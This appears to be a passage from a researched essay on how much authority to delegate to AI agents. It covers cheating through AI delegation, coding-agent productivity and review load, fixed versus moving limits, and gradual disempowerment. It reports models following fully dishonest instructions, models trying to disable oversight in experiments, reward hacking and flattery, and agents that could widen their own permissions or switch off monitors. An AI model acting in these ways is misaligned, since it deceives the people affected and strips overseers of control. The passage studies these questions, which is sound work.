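In the basic task, participants saw a die roll and reported the result, and higher reports earned them more money. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others had a machine report for them. Of those who used a machine, one group wrote explicit rules, such as which number to report after rolling a two. A second group picked the data that would train the machine. A third group only set a goal on a dial that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

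About 95% of people were honest when they reported for themselves. The share fell to about 75% among those who gave a machine explicit rules. Among those who gave it a goal, only 12% to 16% were honest, and the group that chose its training data was between the rules and goal groups. So people cheated most when they could get a false report from the machine without explicitly asking for one. The pattern held whether participants had to delegate or chose to.

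The goal-setting figure probably needs careful interpretation. Anyone who turned the dial away from full accuracy counted as dishonest, but a person who moved it slightly may not have known how much lying would follow. The sums were also small, and no one else visibly lost anything. It is uncertain whether a manager would behave the same way with a customer's money when an auditor might later read the instructions.

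In other experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a large language model. Participants weren't consistently more likely to ask a machine to cheat. But when the instructions called for complete dishonesty, human agents followed them roughly 25% to 40% of the time, and the AI models roughly 60% to 95%, depending on the model and the task. The experiments used older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models may refuse more or less often.

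The human agents' refusals complicate DeBardeleben's argument. The participants were strangers in an online study and had little to fear, so something other than fear of punishment must have held many of them back. An employer who replaces a clerk with an AI agent may lose that restraint. A clerk who receives a dishonest order can refuse, and colleagues may hear about it.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder to be ethical did little to reduce cheating. An explicit ban on misreporting in that particular task worked best, though some cheating usually remained.

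These results bear on how courts should look for fault. A manager who tells an agent to "maximise recovered debts" has not ordered it to deceive anyone, and a search of her messages would find nothing incriminating. But if she had good reason to expect that the agent would mislead people to reach the target, she should be held responsible for choosing that goal as if she had explicitly told the agent to mislead them.

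## What limits cost, and whether some authority should never be handed over

Limits on an agent delay work and take up people's time. The law requires a few of them regardless of these drawbacks, but for the rest a delegator has to consider what the agent would achieve with more authority. The best evidence comes from software companies, which record every change to their code. But most of this evidence measures activity, and a company can double the number of changes it makes without producing anything more that its customers want.

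### What the extra activity is worth

Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). It doesn't explain how it made the comparison, and developers who choose to let agents run unattended may already have been producing more than their colleagues.

The time saved on clicking can't account for much of a 25% gain. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day at 15 seconds each spends about 12 minutes on them, which is under 3% of an eight-hour day. The rest would have to come from agents that no longer wait for an answer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually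 runs three or four sessions at once. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. A gain of 25% is therefore plausible, though Zhou still had to review the pull requests in the morning.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) had much better data. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as before the goal.

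That figure includes anything else that raised output across the company. When the researchers compared developers who adopted AI with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate of AI's effect fell to 1.46 times. Two other statistical methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

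The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But as He and colleagues acknowledge, these figures don't measure how much the added code accomplishes. The company also had many new projects and no cap on AI spending, so most other companies should probably expect smaller gains. In this company's older code, the estimated gain was about 12%, and the true gain may have been zero.

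Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, come closer to measuring value by following code through to release. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Tools that complete code as developers type raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone to 180%. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

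Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the drop. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software. Comparing 140% with 30% is fairer, and the difference is still large.

Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. In a simplified version, let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, both equal to 1 before AI arrives. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither input can replace the other at all. If the two inputs have equal weight, output is

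Y = (½ × X^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

In this model, doubling the amount of code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. A tenfold increase in code raises output by about 26%, and adding even more code would raise it little further. Giving a coding agent more autonomy therefore raises output very little once human effort limits it. Giving the agent authority over review and release would raise output more, but those are the last steps at which anyone can stop a mistake before it reaches customers.

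Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but the total use of apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. These figures leave out software that companies write for themselves, and a small tool can be valuable even if its author is the only user. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 16.46 million public code commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, but it cautions that more public activity doesn't establish how much more usable software exists.

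The two academic studies measured the effect of using AI tools, not of giving an agent more authority. Only Anthropic's 25% figure concerns different levels of supervision, and it is the least well documented of these figures. A trial that randomly assigned teams to auto mode or manual approval could measure finished work, hours spent and harm.

### Who pays for the supervision

Suppose a change to a program takes a developer 60 minutes to write and a colleague ten minutes to review, or 70 minutes in all. With an agent, the developer spends ten minutes explaining the job. The colleague needs 20 minutes for the review, because nobody on the team wrote the code. One change in five turns out to be unusable, and the developer has to start again by hand. The average cost is then

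10 + 20 + 0.2 × 70 = 44 minutes

The team saves 26 minutes per change, because the developer saves 38 minutes and the colleague loses 12. If the team counts only how much each developer writes, it will overestimate the gain and may not notice that its reviewers are falling behind. If more than about 57% of the agent's changes are unusable, the team loses time overall.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number but reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by having software do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total had also grown, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share with a written human review fell from 39% to 21%.

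This may have done little harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But those measures don't cover outages or code that gets harder to maintain, and He and colleagues don't rule out such harms.

Other companies may not have cut back on review as much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people at 224 organisations reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written with AI in open-source projects had received no outside review or comment.

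AI tools also cost money, though less than people's time. At the company in He's study, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. That works out at about $19 per pull request, which is cheap if the tool saves a developer even half an hour.

### The case for a limit that never moves

Some researchers think that certain kinds of authority should stay with people whatever the costs and benefits. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank AI systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model produces text that doesn't affect what the program does next. At higher levels, it chooses between paths, picks tools and decides when to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They define full autonomy as the ability to do this beyond constraints people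 set in advance.

The researchers examined how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that it increases both benefits and risks for some values, such as efficiency, but mainly increases the risks for safety, privacy and security. For example, developers who control which code an agent can run can block it from contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code may find a way around the block that the developers hadn't foreseen. The researchers favour "semi-autonomous" systems, which leave people some control.

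Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1980 false alarm in which computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a good reason to keep people in charge of decisions that could start a war, but it is less relevant to an agent that sorts invoices.

Their definition is also hard to apply. Claude Code writes and runs new code, which puts it at the top of their scale. But if it works in a sandbox, it stays within constraints that people have set, so it isn't fully autonomous by their definition. The strength of the sandbox then matters more than whether the agent writes code. Their evidence is also limited, because they collected claims about agents from research, marketing and news, which can show possible harms but not how often they happen.

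In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) define full autonomy differently. Their three levels are systems that pursue objectives people set, systems that adapt to changes in their surroundings, and systems that develop their own objectives. They object to third-level systems that operate without "responsible human oversight".

The most serious of their 12 arguments is that such a system might replace its original goal with one that threatens humanity. They cite experiments in which models tried to disable oversight after researchers strongly pushed them to pursue a goal. Their other arguments include bias, security flaws, job losses and people's readiness to believe what AI tells them. They also respond to six counterarguments, including the suggestion that developers can simply build friendly AI. They reply that developers already try to, and that the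 training methods developers use can produce flattery and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

Adewumi and colleagues reject an expiry date for the rule because some of their reasons for it will always apply. That seems right for people's need to feel useful, which won't disappear when software makes fewer mistakes. It is less convincing for security flaws, since a system could improve enough to change the balance of risks and benefits.

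A larger weakness of the rule is that it lets each industry decide what responsible oversight means. If a clerk who approves 500 payments a day counts as oversight, the rule prohibits very little. It also wouldn't have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because that agent was trying to complete a task someone had given it.

### The case for limits that move

A fixed limit on AI authority gives up more benefit as systems improve. Suppose a hospital fills 100,000 prescriptions a month, and its pharmacists miss 30 dangerous drug combinations. Software that could block prescriptions by itself would miss ten. A rule that only pharmacists can block prescriptions therefore lets through 20 more dangerous ones a month than the software would. If the next version misses only two, the difference grows to 28. The patients harmed by those prescriptions won't appear in any list of AI incidents, since no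 AI was involved. If Anthropic is right that people already give models less autonomy than the models can handle, such losses may be common.

This is the main argument for letting limits move with reliability, as in the staged procedure for the refund agent. But moving a limit this way requires evidence of reliability, and for some decisions nobody can collect enough. To support the claim that an error rate is below one in a billion, a delegator would need about three billion error-free trials. Nobody can run even a few realistic trials of a decision to launch nuclear missiles. A delegator who insists on evidence would therefore keep that decision, which is also what Mitchell and colleagues want.

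A similar argument supports never giving an agent control over its own limits. If it can widen its permissions, switch off its monitor or prevent people from withdrawing its access, they may be unable to restrict it when its record gets worse. This rule is much narrower than a ban on agents that write code, and a company can enforce it with ordinary access controls.

Fixed limits are also practical because nobody has to defend them again every time a competitor moves faster. But people may try to work around a limit they consider pointless, and constant prompts were pushing Gusto's engineers to do that. A short list of fixed limits with obvious reasons is probably easier to maintain than a long one.

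### When many reasonable grants add up

Suppose an insurer has 100 people handling claims. Each year it gives an agent another tenth of the original work and cuts its staff in proportion. After k years, taking back the most recent tenth would increase each remaining employee's workload by a fraction of

1 / (10 − k)

An insurer can make a sensible decision every year and still end up unable to do without an AI agent. Suppose it hands the agent a tenth of its original work each year and cuts staff in proportion. Taking back only the latest tenth would increase the remaining staff's workload by 11% after the first year and 20% after the fifth, so each grant looks fairly easy to reverse. Taking back all the work after k years would multiply their workload by 10 / (10 − k), which is two after five years and ten after nine. Even this assumes that the remaining staff remember how to do work they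 gave up years ago.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, people lose influence even if they keep their legal rights. Competition makes it hard for any one firm or country to hold back. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another, for example when companies that employ few people lobby for laws that suit them. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could become irreversible.

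The company in He's study went through a small version of this. Its developers let AI write more of their code, which produced more changes than reviewers could handle. The company then had software review the code, and later began approving some changes automatically. By the end, it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Each step was a reasonable response to the one before. The company could probably still reverse these steps, but only by accepting far fewer changes or hiring many more reviewers.

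AI companies are also delegating the development of AI. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People supervise this work, and leading research doesn't include the right to set the company's goals. The figure is rough because Anthropic measured it itself, using its own models to make the ratings. Still, such a fast rise gives supervisors little time to learn which of their checks work. If they review research as thinly as many developers review code, they could keep formal authority over it while losing much of their real authority.

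In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a more personal loss of control. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that risked leaving people with false beliefs, value judgments that weren't really their own, or plans that went against their values. They found severe risks in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, though the rate was higher for subjects such as relationships. In some cases, Claude wrote entire personal messages that users apparently sent word for word.

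These conversations became more common over time, and users rated them more favourably than others. That is a problem for anyone who uses customer satisfaction to decide how much authority an AI system should have. But the study measured the potential for harm, and the researchers usually couldn't see what people did afterwards. The study also looked at individual conversations, so it provides little evidence that societies are losing control in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

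One objection to the argument that handing authority to AI could disempower people is that they have handed over decisions to doctors, officials and markets for centuries, and have often gained by it. Few people in rich countries can grow their own food, yet they don't usually feel disempowered by this. The comparison is imperfect, because farmers still depend on other people as customers and voters, while a fully automated economy might not.

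AI could also help people keep their influence. A system that faithfully serves its user might warn her about a harmful law or help her negotiate with an employer. This is a strong objection if such systems are widely available and remain faithful, but competition would still put pressure on firms to delegate. A firm's AI might correctly advise that everyone would be better off delegating less, but the firm could still lose customers if it alone followed the advice.

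The productivity evidence is another reason for doubt. If code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, better AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, which should increase people's influence. But that higher value also gives companies a strong reason to automate the work next. The argument is also hard to test, because nobody knows how much delegation would be too much to reverse.

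A single company can at least get a better idea of whether it could take work back from an AI agent. If the insurer had its staff handle a random tenth of the agent's claims for one week each year, it would lose some of the savings from automation, but it would find out how long the work takes and who still knows how to do it.

### What people want to keep for themselves

People may also want to keep a task that an AI system could do well. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each participant considered one from each area. For the main question, participants rated how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

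| Area of life | Average preference for automation, 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work and professional support | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Participants wanted no automation in 32% of answers about mental health, compared with 10% of those about travel. In personal finance, they wanted no automation in 19% of answers and full automation in 17%, a disagreement that an average can hide.

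People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, even after the researchers adjusted for trust and other factors. The effect was small, as going from the lowest to the highest level of this worry lowered the preference for automation by about 0.3 points, while the same change in trust raised it by about 1.9. Concern about privacy made no detectable difference after the same adjustments.

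Because the question asked people to imagine an AI that could do the whole task, their answers are some evidence that reliability isn't the only reason to limit an AI's authority. But participants still differed in how much they trusted the AI, so many of them were probably also thinking about errors.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which an AI system does much of the work and a person keeps authority over important decisions. One participant wanted AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Yet only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say, while 48% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result. Some people may have assumed they would have the final say. The researchers asked only people who wanted at least some automation, so the answers don't represent those who wanted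 none.

The participants probably knew more about AI than most people do, and 62% had a positive view of it. They were also judging imaginary tasks, and someone whose agent had just deleted her email might answer differently.

Some people who use agents every day also keep certain tasks for themselves. Zhou lets auto mode handle all his coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he checks the review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. He told Vorwerck he doesn't like Claude to act on his behalf when he is communicating with another person, so a lower error rate might not change his mind. By contrast, in a quarter of the survey answers about communication, people gave the AI the entire task.
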